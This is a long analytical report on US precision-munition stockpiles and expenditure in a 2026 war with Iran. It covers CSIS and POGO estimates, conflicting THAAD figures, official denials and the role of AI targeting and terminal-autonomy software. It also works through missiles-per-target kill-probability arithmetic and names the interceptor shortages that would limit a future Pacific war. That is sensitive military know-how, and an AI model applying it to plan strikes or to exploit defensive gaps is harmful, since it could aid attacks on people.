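# Precision and AI-enabled long-range munitions in recent wars, and the limits set by running low on them

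## The weapons, the recent wars and what running out means

The United States suspended its air strikes on Iran late on 24 July 2026, after 13 nights of bombing (Reuters, *After Trump Pauses Bombing, Iran Signals It Will Halt Strikes as Well*, 2026). At a White House meeting that day, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned President Donald Trump about the state of US munitions stocks, according to Israel Hayom's *Why Trump put a wider Iran offensive on hold* (2026). It is unclear whether the warning influenced the decision.

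Strike campaigns and missile defence now depend on precision munitions, which are bombs, missiles and armed drones that steer themselves to a chosen point or object. One or two of them can do what once took dozens of unguided bombs. The more capable types are slow and expensive to build, and recent wars have used some of them much faster than factories replace them. The journalist Steven John (2026) reports in *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild* that the US military bought an average of 86 Tomahawk cruise missiles a year over the past decade and has fired more than 1,000 in the war with Iran. Over the same decade armed forces have adopted artificial intelligence (AI) that helps them find targets faster, but this does not solve the supply problem when a headquarters has more targets than weapons.

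Claims about such shortages usually depend on stockpiles and expenditure. A stockpile is the number of usable weapons of one type that a state holds on a given date, and expenditure is the number of that type fired in a stated period. Both are counted separately for each type because a state can own tens of thousands of guided bombs and still be short of the missiles that defend its bases.

### Three groups of weapon

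Long-range missiles let a ship, aircraft or ground launcher fire from outside the reach of most enemy air defences. The Tomahawk, in service since the 1980s, flies like a small pilotless aircraft. The navy launches it from ships and submarines, which can fire from international waters without another government's permission. The Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM) is a stealthy missile that bombers and fighters carry. The US Army fires the Precision Strike Missile (PrSM), which it began to receive only in 2023, from a rocket launcher on land, so the army needs friendly territory within about 500 km of the target.

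Short-range guided bombs do much the same damage as long-range missiles for far less money. The best known is the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that ground crews fit to an ordinary bomb. It adds movable fins and a navigation unit that steers the bomb to a set of coordinates. Half of the bombs land within 5 to 30 metres of the aim point, according to *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 study of US weapons stocks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. A 1,000-pound bomb with a JDAM kit costs less than $100,000 and a JASSM costs $2.6 million, according to the same study, though both put 1,000 pounds of payload on the target accurately. The extra money pays for the missile's longer range, which keeps the aircraft and its crew away from enemy air defences.

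Interceptors are missiles that destroy incoming missiles, aircraft or drones. The Patriot system's current interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, protects a base or a city against aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) intercepts only ballistic missiles, at higher altitudes and longer ranges than the PAC-3 MSE. Ships carry the Standard Missile 3 (SM-3), which hits ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, and the Standard Missile 6 (SM-6), which is used mainly against aircraft and cruise missiles.

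| Group | Weapon | Launched from | Range (approx.) | Unit cost (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile | Tomahawk | Ships, submarines | 1,600 km | $2.5 million |
| Long-range missile | JASSM-ER (extended range) | Bombers, fighters | 800 km or more | $2.6 million |
| Long-range missile | PrSM | Army rocket launchers | Over 500 km | $1.6 million |
| Short-range guided bomb | JDAM | Bombers, fighters | 25 km | $66,000 for the kit |
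| Short-range guided bomb | Small Diameter Bomb I | Bombers, fighters | 70 km or more | $67,000 |
| Interceptor | Patriot PAC-3 MSE | Ground | Tens of km | $4 million |
| Interceptor | THAAD | Ground | 200 km | $13–15 million |
| Interceptor | SM-6 | Ships | Over 200 km | $4–5 million |
| Interceptor | SM-3 | Ships | Several hundred km or more | $10–30 million, by version |

The prices of the JASSM and the two bombs come from CSIS, which took them from the Pentagon's budget documents for fiscal year 2026. The other prices are round numbers from public US budget data. Unit costs change from year to year with the version and the size of the order, so a difference of 10 or 20 per cent between two published prices rarely means that one is wrong. Interceptor ranges are less precise than the prices because they depend on the target's speed and height, and the Pentagon does not publish exact figures.

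One-way attack drones, cheap unmanned aircraft that destroy themselves on their targets, fall between the groups. The American one, LUCAS, is a copy of the Iranian Shahed-136. It costs about $35,000, flies some 800 km and carries a 40-pound warhead. Each pound of warhead costs about $875, compared with $2,600 for the JASSM and less than $100 for the bomb with a JDAM kit. The drone is a cheap way to hit a distant target if the target is soft enough for a 40-pound warhead to damage.

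How much a shortage hurts depends largely on what can replace the missing weapon. An attacker who has destroyed the enemy's air defences can fly close and drop JDAMs, as US forces did over Iran as the campaign went on. A defender against drones can use guns, small laser-guided rockets, cheap interceptor drones or air-to-air missiles, although one such missile, the AMRAAM, costs about $1 million, or thirty times the price of a LUCAS. Against ballistic missiles, CSIS sees no good substitute for the Patriot, THAAD and Standard Missile interceptors.

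### Where AI enters

AI comes into this picture at three places, and each has its own effect on how many weapons a war uses up.

The best-known use of AI is in the search for targets. An AI targeting system is software that finds targets, ranks them or matches them to weapons, for people to approve. The leading American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with algorithms for labelling objects in drone video. Such a system combines satellite images, video, radar tracks and written intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models mark objects that look like launchers, radars or vehicles, and the software ranks them and suggests an aircraft or ship in range with a suitable weapon. An officer then accepts or rejects the suggestion. This cuts the hours of staff work between a first sighting and an approved target. Faster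 approvals can empty the stockpile faster, but the matching step can also save scarce missiles by suggesting a JDAM when one would be enough.

Much of what is called AI in these weapons is older and simpler technology. A JDAM follows coordinates and does not recognise anything. A Tomahawk compares the ground below it with stored maps and pictures, a technique from the 1970s and 1980s. Terminal autonomy is a weapon's ability to find or hold its target in the last part of its flight without a human steering it, and machine learning has made it practical on small, cheap drones. This autonomy matters most where jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot, as it constantly does in Ukraine. The drone's camera and an onboard image model keep it on the target after the pilot has lost the picture. Commanders need fewer weapons for each target when each weapon hits more often.

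Software also helps to plan defence. When radar picks up an incoming missile, a computer predicts where it will land, works out which battery can reach it and recommends how many interceptors to fire. If the missile is heading for empty ground, the crew can let it fall and keep the interceptor. Most of this is ordinary physics and arithmetic that crews have relied on for decades. Newer learning methods apply to harder problems, such as telling a drone from a bird or a warhead from debris, and dividing targets among many batteries. Better software for these problems saves interceptors directly, because crews fire fewer at objects that pose no threat and duplicate each other's shots less often.

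### The recent wars

Russia has been firing missiles and drones at Ukraine since February 2022, and both countries have kept producing weapons as they fight. From late 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked shipping in the Red Sea. According to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, US warships fired hundreds of Standard Missiles in that campaign, but used fewer as crews learned to bring down drones with cheaper weapons. In June 2025 Israel and Iran fought for twelve days, during which the United States helped defend Israel against ballistic missiles and bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

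The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has drawn much more heavily on American munitions stocks than the Red Sea campaign or the twelve-day war of 2025. The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck nuclear and military sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations overview *Conflict With Iran* (2026). Iran responded by firing on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, effectively closing it. On 1 March it also attacked US bases across the region with ballistic missiles and one-way attack drones, one of which killed six American soldiers in Kuwait.

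Ismay's chronology in *US-Iran war enters sixth month and a period of greater uncertainty* also records two American strikes on the first day. A salvo of Tomahawks (a group of missiles fired to arrive close together) killed 175 people at an elementary school in Minab, most of them children, and PrSM fire killed 21 people at a sports hall, a school and two residential areas. By late July neither the White House nor the Pentagon had publicly acknowledged responsibility. Precision measures how close a weapon lands to the point its crew chose, so a precise weapon can still hit the wrong place if the crew chose the wrong point.

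The air and missile campaign lasted 39 days. By 6 April US forces had hit more than 13,000 targets, or over 330 a day. Long-range missiles made up a large share of the weapons used in the first few days and a much smaller share later. Trump announced a ceasefire on 7 April.

Fighting resumed after the ceasefire. The United States announced a blockade of Iranian ports on 12 April, after talks in Pakistan failed, and by 27 May American strikes had restarted, according to the dated list in PBS's *Trump frequently announces he's halting strikes in Iran but they keep happening*. On 17 June Trump signed a memorandum that called for a permanent end to hostilities and gave the two sides 60 days to settle the future of Iran's nuclear programme. Six days later Iran attacked a commercial ship in the strait and US aircraft struck back. Larger American strikes began on 8 July and hit 170 targets in the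 first 48 hours. Nightly bombing began on 11 July after an attack on a container ship, and Iran responded each time by striking neighbouring countries that host US bases. The pause of 24 July followed.

US forces paused only briefly after what they called a "heavy wave of strikes" on 29 July. They confirmed no more until 30 August, when they hit Revolutionary Guard crews preparing to launch sea mines by rocket into the strait, as OPB reported in *US strikes Iranian rocket launchers on the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Psaledakis and Hafezi (2026) described the barrage of 1 September and Iran's retaliation as the most serious escalation in weeks.

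By mid-November the two governments were in a stalemate, and each acted as if time favoured it, according to Nakhoul and Irish's *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026). Their diplomatic sources thought that fighting could resume before a way out appeared. The American death toll had reached 23, according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026), and Iran was still claiming to shoot down US drones, including a LUCAS. In early December the United States was relying mainly on its blockade. US Central Command said on 3 December that it had redirected 163 commercial vessels, while Iran claimed that another tanker had struck a mine, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. A day later Trump warned that further military action could come "very quickly, very soon", as ANI reported in *We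 can finish them off whenever we want* (2026).

The war has come in bursts, so any count of weapons fired depends heavily on its cutoff date. The total in *Last Rounds?* stops at the April ceasefire and leaves out all of July.

### What "running out" can mean

Newspapers and officials use "running out" for three different conditions, and evidence of one is often weak evidence of the others.

Running out can simply mean having no rounds left, which American crews call going "Winchester". This often happens to a single ship or battery. CSIS estimates that a US destroyer or cruiser typically carries between 10 and 61 Tomahawks, and since warships cannot yet reload these missiles at sea, a ship that has fired them must return to port for more. A THAAD battery has six launchers with eight interceptors each, so it can fire 48 before reloading. A whole country very rarely runs out of any type of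 munition. PrSM has probably come closest because it is new and scarce. An Army official reportedly said that the war had used up the entire inventory, but other officials said that some remained.

A state can also have too few weapons for the war it is fighting before its depots are empty. This happened to NATO's European members over Libya in 2011, years before Project Maven existed. Within a month of the air campaign's start in March, British, French and other European air forces were running short of laser-guided bombs, NATO and American officials told the Washington Post. The United States had plenty, but its bombs did not fit the British- and French-made aircraft that were flying most of the strike missions. In June Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, complained in Brussels that many allies were short of munitions only 11 weeks into an operation against a poorly armed opponent,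 and that the United States had to make up the difference. These air forces ran short because they had bought too few bombs for a campaign longer than a few weeks, not because software had flooded them with targets.

For the Iran war, CSIS reached the opposite judgement in April, that the United States had enough munitions to continue under any plausible scenario. It reasoned that cheap bombs had largely replaced long-range missiles and that Iran's fire had collapsed. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but a week into the war its drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and its missile launches by 90 per cent. The argument about bombs is solid as long as American aircraft control the sky. The argument about Iran's fire is weaker, because the need for interceptors depends on how much Iran can and will fire, and the margin has narrowed. John,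 citing later CSIS work, reports that the war had used about two-thirds of the pre-war Patriot stock by November. *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026), a CSIS update of 10 November, found some stocks in good shape and a few critically short. Trump was weighing a return to bombing at the time.

The third condition is having too few weapons for the next war, and most analysts who speak of an American shortage mean this one. They usually have in mind a war with China, which has strong air defences and thousands of missiles of its own. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) points out that CSIS calls seven missile types critical because their stocks take a long time to rebuild and they would be important in a Pacific war. The label does not mean that they have nearly run out. Some weapons are short in this sense without having been fired much. US forces used few or no long-range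 anti-ship missiles against Iran, but CSIS still expects a war with a strong naval power to exhaust them quickly. New missiles take two to four years to arrive after the Pentagon signs a contract, so a low stock leaves a window of vulnerability, a period in which the country holds too few for a war it might have to fight.

Nobody can confirm this last kind of shortage by counting weapons, because it compares a stockpile with the needs of a war that has not happened. The comparison depends on assumptions about the enemy, the length of the fighting and the help of allies, and careful analysts can disagree about all of them. Such a shortage can still affect a war in progress, because a government that wants to keep a reserve for the Pacific may stop firing a missile in the Middle East while it still has hundreds left.

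The argument in Washington after the July pause shows how easily people confuse the different meanings of running out. Several American newspapers and broadcasters reported a dwindling supply of munitions. The Washington Examiner's *Trump hits pause on Iran war, amid reports of depleted US munitions* (2026) contrasts those reports with Trump's reply that the country had "far more than we need". CSIS's research supports his claim for guided bombs and the war with Iran, but contradicts it for Patriot and THAAD interceptors and a war with China.

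## Estimating how many missiles a country had and has fired

The United States keeps the size of its missile stocks secret but publishes how many missiles it buys. Each year the Pentagon sends Congress budget books that list orders and expected deliveries for every type, and outside analysts use them to estimate how many missiles the country had when a war began. The best-known estimates for the war with Iran come from Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, and Chris Park at CSIS, who published figures for seven missile types at the April ceasefire and have revised them several times since. Most percentages in news reports come from their work or from officials who leak parts of the Pentagon's own count.

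### From purchases to a prewar stockpile

The calculation starts with a budget document, exhibit P-5, that lists the number of missiles of each version bought each year. Another, exhibit P-21, gives the delivery schedule, which analysts need because a missile that Congress paid for in 2024 may not exist yet. CSIS added up the missiles that the Pentagon expected to receive by February 2026, the month the war began, and left out those bought for foreign customers or for research. It assumed that a missile stays usable for 20 years, so it counted only deliveries from fiscal year 2005 onwards.

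Then come the deductions. Cancian and Park took 5 per cent off total deliveries for training shots and test firings. They also subtracted the missiles that US forces had fired in earlier campaigns or handed to Ukraine from their own depots:

prewar stock = 95% of deliveries since 2005 − missiles fired in earlier wars − missiles given away from US stocks

THAAD is a useful example because its numbers are small. In April CSIS estimated that the United States had 360 THAAD interceptors before the war. American crews had fired more than 150 in June 2025, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, and none had gone to Ukraine. Adding the 150 back gives 510. At 95 per cent of deliveries, that implies the army had received about 537 interceptors in all. If crews had actually fired 180 in 2025, the prewar stock would have been 330, and 190 interceptors fired in 2026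 would be 58 per cent of it instead of 53.

Errors in counting the missiles fired in earlier wars matter much less when the stock is large. According to CSIS, the US Navy fired at least 135 Tomahawks at the Houthis, 24 at Iran in June 2025 and 16 at Islamic State sites in Nigeria that December. Those 175 missiles are less than 6 per cent of a prewar stock of more than 3,100. The 80 or so SM-3s that warships fired in June 2025 are equal to about a fifth of the 410 that CSIS estimates were left.

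Estimates of the Patriot stock depend most heavily on the assumptions. Ukraine has received about 600 Patriot interceptors, but only some came from American depots. European governments supplied others, and manufacturers built others for Ukraine under contract. An analyst who subtracted all 600 could understate the American stock by several hundred. About a thousand of the 2,330 interceptors in CSIS's prewar estimate are older PAC-3 missiles. If none of those still worked, the army would have started the war with about 1,330, and CSIS's high estimate of 1,430 fired would be impossible. CSIS also leaves out up to 400 even older PAC-2 interceptors that may remain.

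### From strike reports to missiles fired

The best public evidence of how many missiles a country has fired is a total from officials who have seen the records, and reporters obtained such totals for the Tomahawk and the JASSM. The first version of *Last Rounds?* estimated that more than 850 Tomahawks and more than 1,000 JASSMs had been fired, based on press reports about the war's first month. Fox News repeated these figures. On 24 April, after the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had published later totals, CSIS raised them to more than 1,000 Tomahawks and about 1,100 JASSMs. This increased the estimated share of the prewar Tomahawk stock that had been fired from 27 to 32 per cent, although the ceasefire had begun more than two weeks earlier.

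CSIS had no such total for the interceptors, so it built an estimate from the numbers the Pentagon had released, data from Gulf governments, the list of American units in the region and the way crews had used these weapons before. It is hard to know which country fired an interceptor. The United Arab Emirates has two THAAD batteries of its own and Saudi Arabia has one, and 18 countries besides the United States use Patriot, so an interception over the Gulf may not have used any American missiles. CSIS therefore gives a low and a high estimate, which for Patriot are 370 missiles apart.

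The table shows the April estimates beside the latest share that CSIS has published for each type. The April figures are in Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026) for the strike missiles and *Part 3* (2026) for the interceptors. CSIS rounds its estimates to the nearest ten, according to the notes in beSpacific's *Status of key US Munitions*. The November shares come from J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), an automated summary by an Ohio news site. Its Patriot figure matches the one John reported.

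| Missile | Prewar stock | Fired by the April ceasefire | Share fired by then | Latest share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Over 3,100 | Over 1,000 | About 32% | About a third (November) |
| JASSM | 4,400 | Over 1,100 | About 25% | About a third (November) |
| PrSM | 90 | 40–70 | 44–78% | About half (summer) |
| Patriot PAC-3 | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | 45–61% | About two-thirds (November) |
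| THAAD | 360 (later 452) | 190–290 | 53–81% of 360 | About half (November) |
| SM-3 | 410 | 130–250 | 32–61% | About a third (summer) |
| SM-6 | 1,160 | 190–370 | 16–32% | About a third (summer) |

Some of the change between the columns reflects new firing, most clearly for Patriot. In late July, Cancian and Park estimated in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that fewer than 1,000 interceptors remained. Korte (2026) gives the range as 759 to 827. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) compares the 65 per cent reduction with the 55 per cent that CSIS had reported in April. Ten percentage points of a stock of about 2,300 is some 230 interceptors, which is roughly how many were used in the fighting after the ceasefire.

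A third of 4,400 JASSMs is nearly 1,500, well above the 1,100 that CSIS counted in April. The summer's bombing probably explains part of the gap, and "around a third" may be a rounded figure.

The Standard Missile shares in the last column are less precise than the rest because CSIS gave one combined figure for the SM-2, SM-3 and SM-6. Better evidence comes from Cancian and Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, published in May, which cites Pentagon sources who told CNN that actual use was close to the low estimates. Use was at the low end because American warships stayed in the Arabian Sea and the eastern Mediterranean, away from the Gulf states, where Iran aimed most of its fire. The low estimates for the SM-3 and SM-6 add up to 320 missiles out of 1,570, or 20 per cent. Cohen and Bertrand reported the same share for the two types in April, in *US at risk of running out of missiles*.

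Outsiders can check these estimates only against what officials say in private. Three people familiar with internal Pentagon assessments told Cohen and Bertrand that CSIS's April numbers were close to the classified data. In July a US official told ABC News that the new figures roughly reflected estimated usage. These remarks make it unlikely that CSIS's estimates are all off by a factor of two. They are much weaker evidence for the estimate of any one missile type, because nobody said which types matched or how closely.

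### POGO's burn rates

A burn rate is the number of weapons fired divided by some base, and it can vary greatly with the choice of base. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, reported a Tomahawk burn rate of 478 per cent. If the base were the stockpile, the navy would have fired nearly five times as many Tomahawks as it owned.

POGO's *The American Military's Center of Gravity* calculates burn rates by dividing the number of missiles fired by the number recently delivered. POGO added up purchases from fiscal years 2022 to 2025 and estimated how many of those missiles had arrived before the war. It warns that this is not an estimate of the stockpile, which would require counting decades of purchases and use. A burn rate above 100 per cent therefore means that US forces fired more missiles than they had recently received, and the rest came from older stock.

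POGO gives the number fired only for its middle estimate, 553 Tomahawks, but the other numbers can be calculated from its percentages. Dividing 553 by the middle burn rate, 478.2 per cent, gives a base of about 116 missiles. (POGO counts 145 Tomahawks bought in those years, so it evidently assumed that some had not yet arrived.) Multiplying 116 by the high burn rate, 709 per cent, gives about 820 missiles fired.

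| POGO's estimate | Burn rate (base: recent deliveries) | Tomahawks fired | Share of CSIS's prewar stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 291% | About 340 | 11% |
| Middle | 478% | 553 | 18% |
| High | 709% | About 820 | 26% |

The alarming percentage therefore comes with a low count, since even POGO's high estimate is well short of the more than 1,000 Tomahawks that officials reported. POGO's three phases cover the first 100 hours and then 30 days, about five days less than the whole campaign. That explains only some of the difference, because the Washington Post's figure for the first month alone was more than 850. The more likely cause is that POGO's counts of offensive weapons start from strikes that open-source trackers could confirm, and many launches leave no public trace.

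The gap is wider for Patriot. POGO's middle estimate attributes $1.43 billion to PAC-3 MSE interceptors at over $4 million each, which implies fewer than 360 were fired, while CSIS's low estimate is 1,060. POGO calibrated its interceptor figures to the twelve-day war of 2025 and capped them at earlier stockpile estimates, and both choices may have lowered them.

POGO's choice of base also changes which weapon looks most depleted. Its method cannot support its conclusion that the Tomahawk stockpile is the most depleted. CSIS estimates that the war has used about a third of the Tomahawks and two-thirds of the Patriots. The Tomahawk tops POGO's list because the navy had been buying so few. The JDAM shows the problem more clearly. Its burn rate reaches 148 per cent at POGO's high estimate, yet CSIS counts it among the weapons in good supply because of heavy buying in earlier years.

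The measure is still useful for judging whether purchases have kept pace with use. For that purpose, a legislator learns more from 478 per cent than from "about a third". POGO urges Congress to run the same calculation on the classified figures, which would remove most of the guesswork about both numbers.

### Why the THAAD figures disagree

Between March and November, newspapers variously reported that the United States had used 38 per cent, half or 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors. The figures do not rise steadily over time, as they would if each were a new count of the same thing.

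Several of the estimates came from outside CSIS. Small Wars Journal's *Magazine depth* (2026) includes an early one by the Payne Institute, a research centre at the Colorado School of Mines. The institute published *US Burned Through Up to 80% of THAAD Missiles in Iran War* (2026) in June. In May, US officials described internal assessments to the Washington Post, and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the Post's article as *U.S. bears brunt of Israel's missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* (2026). On 4 August, Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, in *Nearly 80% of interceptors for a key missile defense system depleted*, cited two people familiar with the Pentagon's latest inventory report. The 38 per cent figure comes from an Army Times (2026) report on CSIS's July paper.

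| Month (2026) | Share used | Source | Base | Interceptors behind the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Nearly 40% | Payne Institute, in Small Wars Journal | US-operated interceptors, number not given | First 16 days of the war |
| April | At least half | Cohen and Bertrand, from CSIS | 360 | 190 fired (low estimate) |
| May | Roughly half | Officials, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | Total inventory, about 400 by implication | Over 200 fired in defence of Israel |
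| June | Up to 80% | Payne Institute | Not given | Not given; 290 of 360 would fit |
| July | About 38% | Army Times, from CSIS | 452 | 278 left (high estimate) |
| August | Nearly 80% | Cohen and colleagues, from a leak | Prewar inventory, number not given | Not given |
| November | Around half | J News Network, from CSIS | Prewar inventory, number not given | Not given |

The same estimate can be reported as "at least half" or "up to 80 per cent". CSIS's April range was 190 to 290 interceptors out of 360, or 53 to 81 per cent. Both phrases are accurate, but without "at least" and "up to", the two ends of the range look like conflicting findings.

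In July CSIS revised its estimate of the prewar THAAD stock to 452 interceptors, with 234 to 278 remaining, which meant that 174 to 218, or 38 to 48 per cent, had been used. That share was lower than in the earlier estimate, even though the war had continued. A likely reason is a change in the Pentagon's budget books. The older ones showed no THAAD deliveries to the United States between August 2023 and April 2027, while the newer ones show earlier orders already arriving, apparently because the Pentagon had moved American orders ahead of those of its allies, as Cancian and Park noted in May. Interceptors that CSIS had assumed were still on order would then already have been in stock. Army Times reported the low end of the new range, "about 38%". A week later ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026), citing the same CSIS paper, described the stock as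 reduced by half.

The low end, 38 per cent, does not fit well with what officials told the Washington Post. They said that American crews had fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors to defend Israel alone, which is more than 44 per cent of 452. Any fired to protect American bases in the Gulf would add to that share. The 38 per cent can still be right as a measure of how far the stock had fallen, if new interceptors arrived during the same period.

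The size of this effect can be estimated for Patriot. The Pentagon was due to receive about 20 interceptors a month, according to Cohen and colleagues, or about 100 between the start of the war and late July. If CSIS's count of the remaining interceptors includes those deliveries, crews fired about 100 more than the stock fell by.

The August leak is the hardest figure to interpret. The inventory report that the sources described is presumably based on actual counts, which no outside estimate can match, but CNN published only a percentage, next to CSIS's prewar figure of 452 missiles. Multiplying the two gives about 360 interceptors fired, 70 more than CSIS's highest estimate, and leaves about 90, too few to fill the launchers of two batteries. This calculation is unreliable because the percentage and the prewar figure come from different sources. If the 80 per cent instead refers to CSIS's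 older base of 360, it means 288 missiles fired, which is only 64 per cent of 452.

Other figures from the same leak suggest that the Pentagon and CSIS count different sets of missiles. The sources put Patriot use at roughly half, below CSIS's 65 per cent, and Tomahawk use at close to half, well above CSIS's third. If the Pentagon includes the 400 or so old PAC-2 interceptors, the total would be 2,600 Patriots, and the roughly 1,400 fired would be 54 per cent of it. The navy is overhauling older Tomahawks, and leaving those in the workshop out of the count would raise the share used. Both explanations are guesses. One of the sources also argued to CNN that trading strikes with Iran would never end the war, which gives that person a reason to pick the most worrying number in a report.

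On balance, the public evidence favours an estimate of "around half" for THAAD. The officials' count of more than 200, the upper part of CSIS's July range and the November share all support this. The 80 per cent figure comes either from the top of a range that CSIS has since replaced or from a leak that included no count. The leak still deserves some weight, and a true figure of 60 per cent or more would not be very surprising.

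Old estimates also keep circulating after their authors have revised them. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) summarises an analysis published in October by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. It still gave 190 to 290 interceptors used from a stock of about 360, three months after CSIS had revised its figure to 452. The older figures match CSIS's April estimate for a 39-day campaign, but a reader in October could easily take them for the current state of the stockpile.

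The March estimate also went wrong because the rate of fire in the opening days of a war is a poor guide to the rate later on. From its figure of nearly 40 per cent in 16 days, the Payne Institute calculated that the THAAD stock would be gone within a month at that rate. The arithmetic is right, since using 2.5 per cent a day empties a stock in 40 days. But the campaign lasted 39 days and the stock survived, because Iran launched far fewer missiles after the first week.

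### What the official denials contradict

The Pentagon has not confirmed any of these estimates and has publicly maintained that there is no shortage. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that there is no munitions crisis. His chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in April that the military had "everything it needs to execute" the president's orders, and repeated this almost word for word in July and August. Korte reports that Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the United Nations, told NBC News in July that the military had what it needed "to conduct this campaign" and that the people leaking otherwise belonged in jail.

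These statements are about whether the United States can carry out its current plans. CSIS agrees that it can, at least against Iran, and Cancian told ABC News in August that the country could return to full-scale war there if the president chose. Hegseth's statement is therefore consistent with an estimate that two-thirds of the Patriots are gone. The denials contradict the claim that American forces cannot keep fighting Iran.

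White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly went further, telling CNN in August that the military had more than enough munitions for all of Trump's strategic goals "and beyond". If those goals include defending Taiwan, she was contradicting CSIS, and she gave no figures to support her claim.

An official denial with no missile type, number or date cannot correct an estimate that has all three. Parnell's wording also stayed the same while the army's stock of Patriots fell, by CSIS's estimates, from between 900 and 1,270 at the April ceasefire to about 800 in late July, so it gives no information about the change. The Pentagon could refute CSIS by publishing its own numbers, but it has an ordinary military reason to keep them from Iran and China, so withholding them is not evidence that CSIS is right.

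Officials have been more open about money and time. Hegseth said that refilling the stocks would take "months and years", depending on the weapon. The administration asked Congress for $95 billion for munitions in its 2027 defence budget and another $21 billion in a request for war funding, according to Cancian and Park. On 6 August Trump said that the supply of some powerful munitions was virtually unlimited but that others were "a little bit tighter". He did not name them. A US official told ABC News that the Patriot and THAAD stocks were both "extremely low", but declined to discuss numbers.

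James Lindsay points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) that the administration denies the shortage but has also tried to explain it. Trump and Hegseth say they inherited inadequate stocks because the Biden administration sent weapons to Ukraine without replacing them. Cancian and Park tested that explanation against the Pentagon's list of 102 kinds of item supplied to Ukraine. Only four have played a part in the air war against Iran, and CSIS regards Patriot as the one important case. The explanation does not apply to THAAD, Tomahawk or JASSM, because the United States has not sent any of them to Ukraine.

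## Working out how fast a strike campaign uses long-range missiles

US forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks in the 39 days before the April ceasefire, an average of about 26 a day. Crews fired most heavily at the start, while Iran's air defences still worked, so the average is a poor guide to any particular day. To judge how long a stock would last in another campaign, an analyst has to know what makes daily use rise and fall.

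### From targets to missiles

On the attacking side, expenditure is the product of three numbers:

long-range missiles fired = targets × share of targets that need long range × missiles per target

Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 targets for one day, and 40 per cent of them lie behind working air defences. If planners assign two long-range missiles to each defended target and none to the others, crews fire 800 missiles. If the attacker then destroys enough of the defences to cut the defended share to 5 per cent, the same 1,000 targets require only 100 missiles. That share can change by a factor of eight within a week, while the number of targets and the missiles per target rarely do.

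Missiles per target depend on kill probability, the chance that one weapon destroys what it was fired at. Call it p. One missile fails with probability 1 − p, and n missiles all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A planner who wants to destroy the target with probability P needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no larger than 1 − P. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the planner rounds the answer up. With a kill probability of 0.7 and a required chance of 95 per cent, the sum is ln 0.05 / ln 0.3, or −3.00 / −1.20, which is about 2.5. The planner sends three missiles, and the chance of destroying the target is then 97 per cent.

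| Kill probability of one missile | Missiles for an 80% chance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Air defences lower p. If a missile would destroy its target nine times in ten when nobody shoots at it, and the defenders bring down a third of the missiles, its kill probability falls to 0.6. A planner who wants a 95 per cent chance of destroying the target then needs four missiles instead of two. The attacker fires the extra missiles even if the defenders fail to save the target.

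The formula holds only if the missiles fail independently of one another. If the coordinates are wrong, all three missiles hit the wrong building, and a fourth would too. Extra missiles also fail against a bunker too deep for the warhead.

Attackers can save missiles by firing one, checking the damage and firing again only if the target survived. With a kill probability of 0.7 and a limit of three shots, this uses 1.4 missiles per target on average instead of three. But it is slower, because a Tomahawk takes nearly two hours to fly its full range and a satellite or drone must then photograph the result. That delay is acceptable for a factory but not for a radar that must be disabled before the bombers arrive, so commanders have good reason to fire all three at once on the first night.

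### Counting the targets

Officials and newspapers have reported that US forces struck 12,000, 13,000 or 13,500 targets in Iran. The totals come from different dates, and the highest probably counts weapons instead of targets.

The first day's figure comes from Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). Israel National News reported the next figure from remarks by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign as Operation Epic Fury. The later totals come from three Central Command fact sheets: *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* of 6 April (2026). The figure for 1 April comes from Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026).

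| Date (2026) | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Just under 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | About 300 |
| 12 March | About 6,000 | About 450 |
| 28 March | Over 11,000 | About 310 |
| 1 April | Over 12,300 | About 325 |
| 6 April | Over 13,000 | About 140 |

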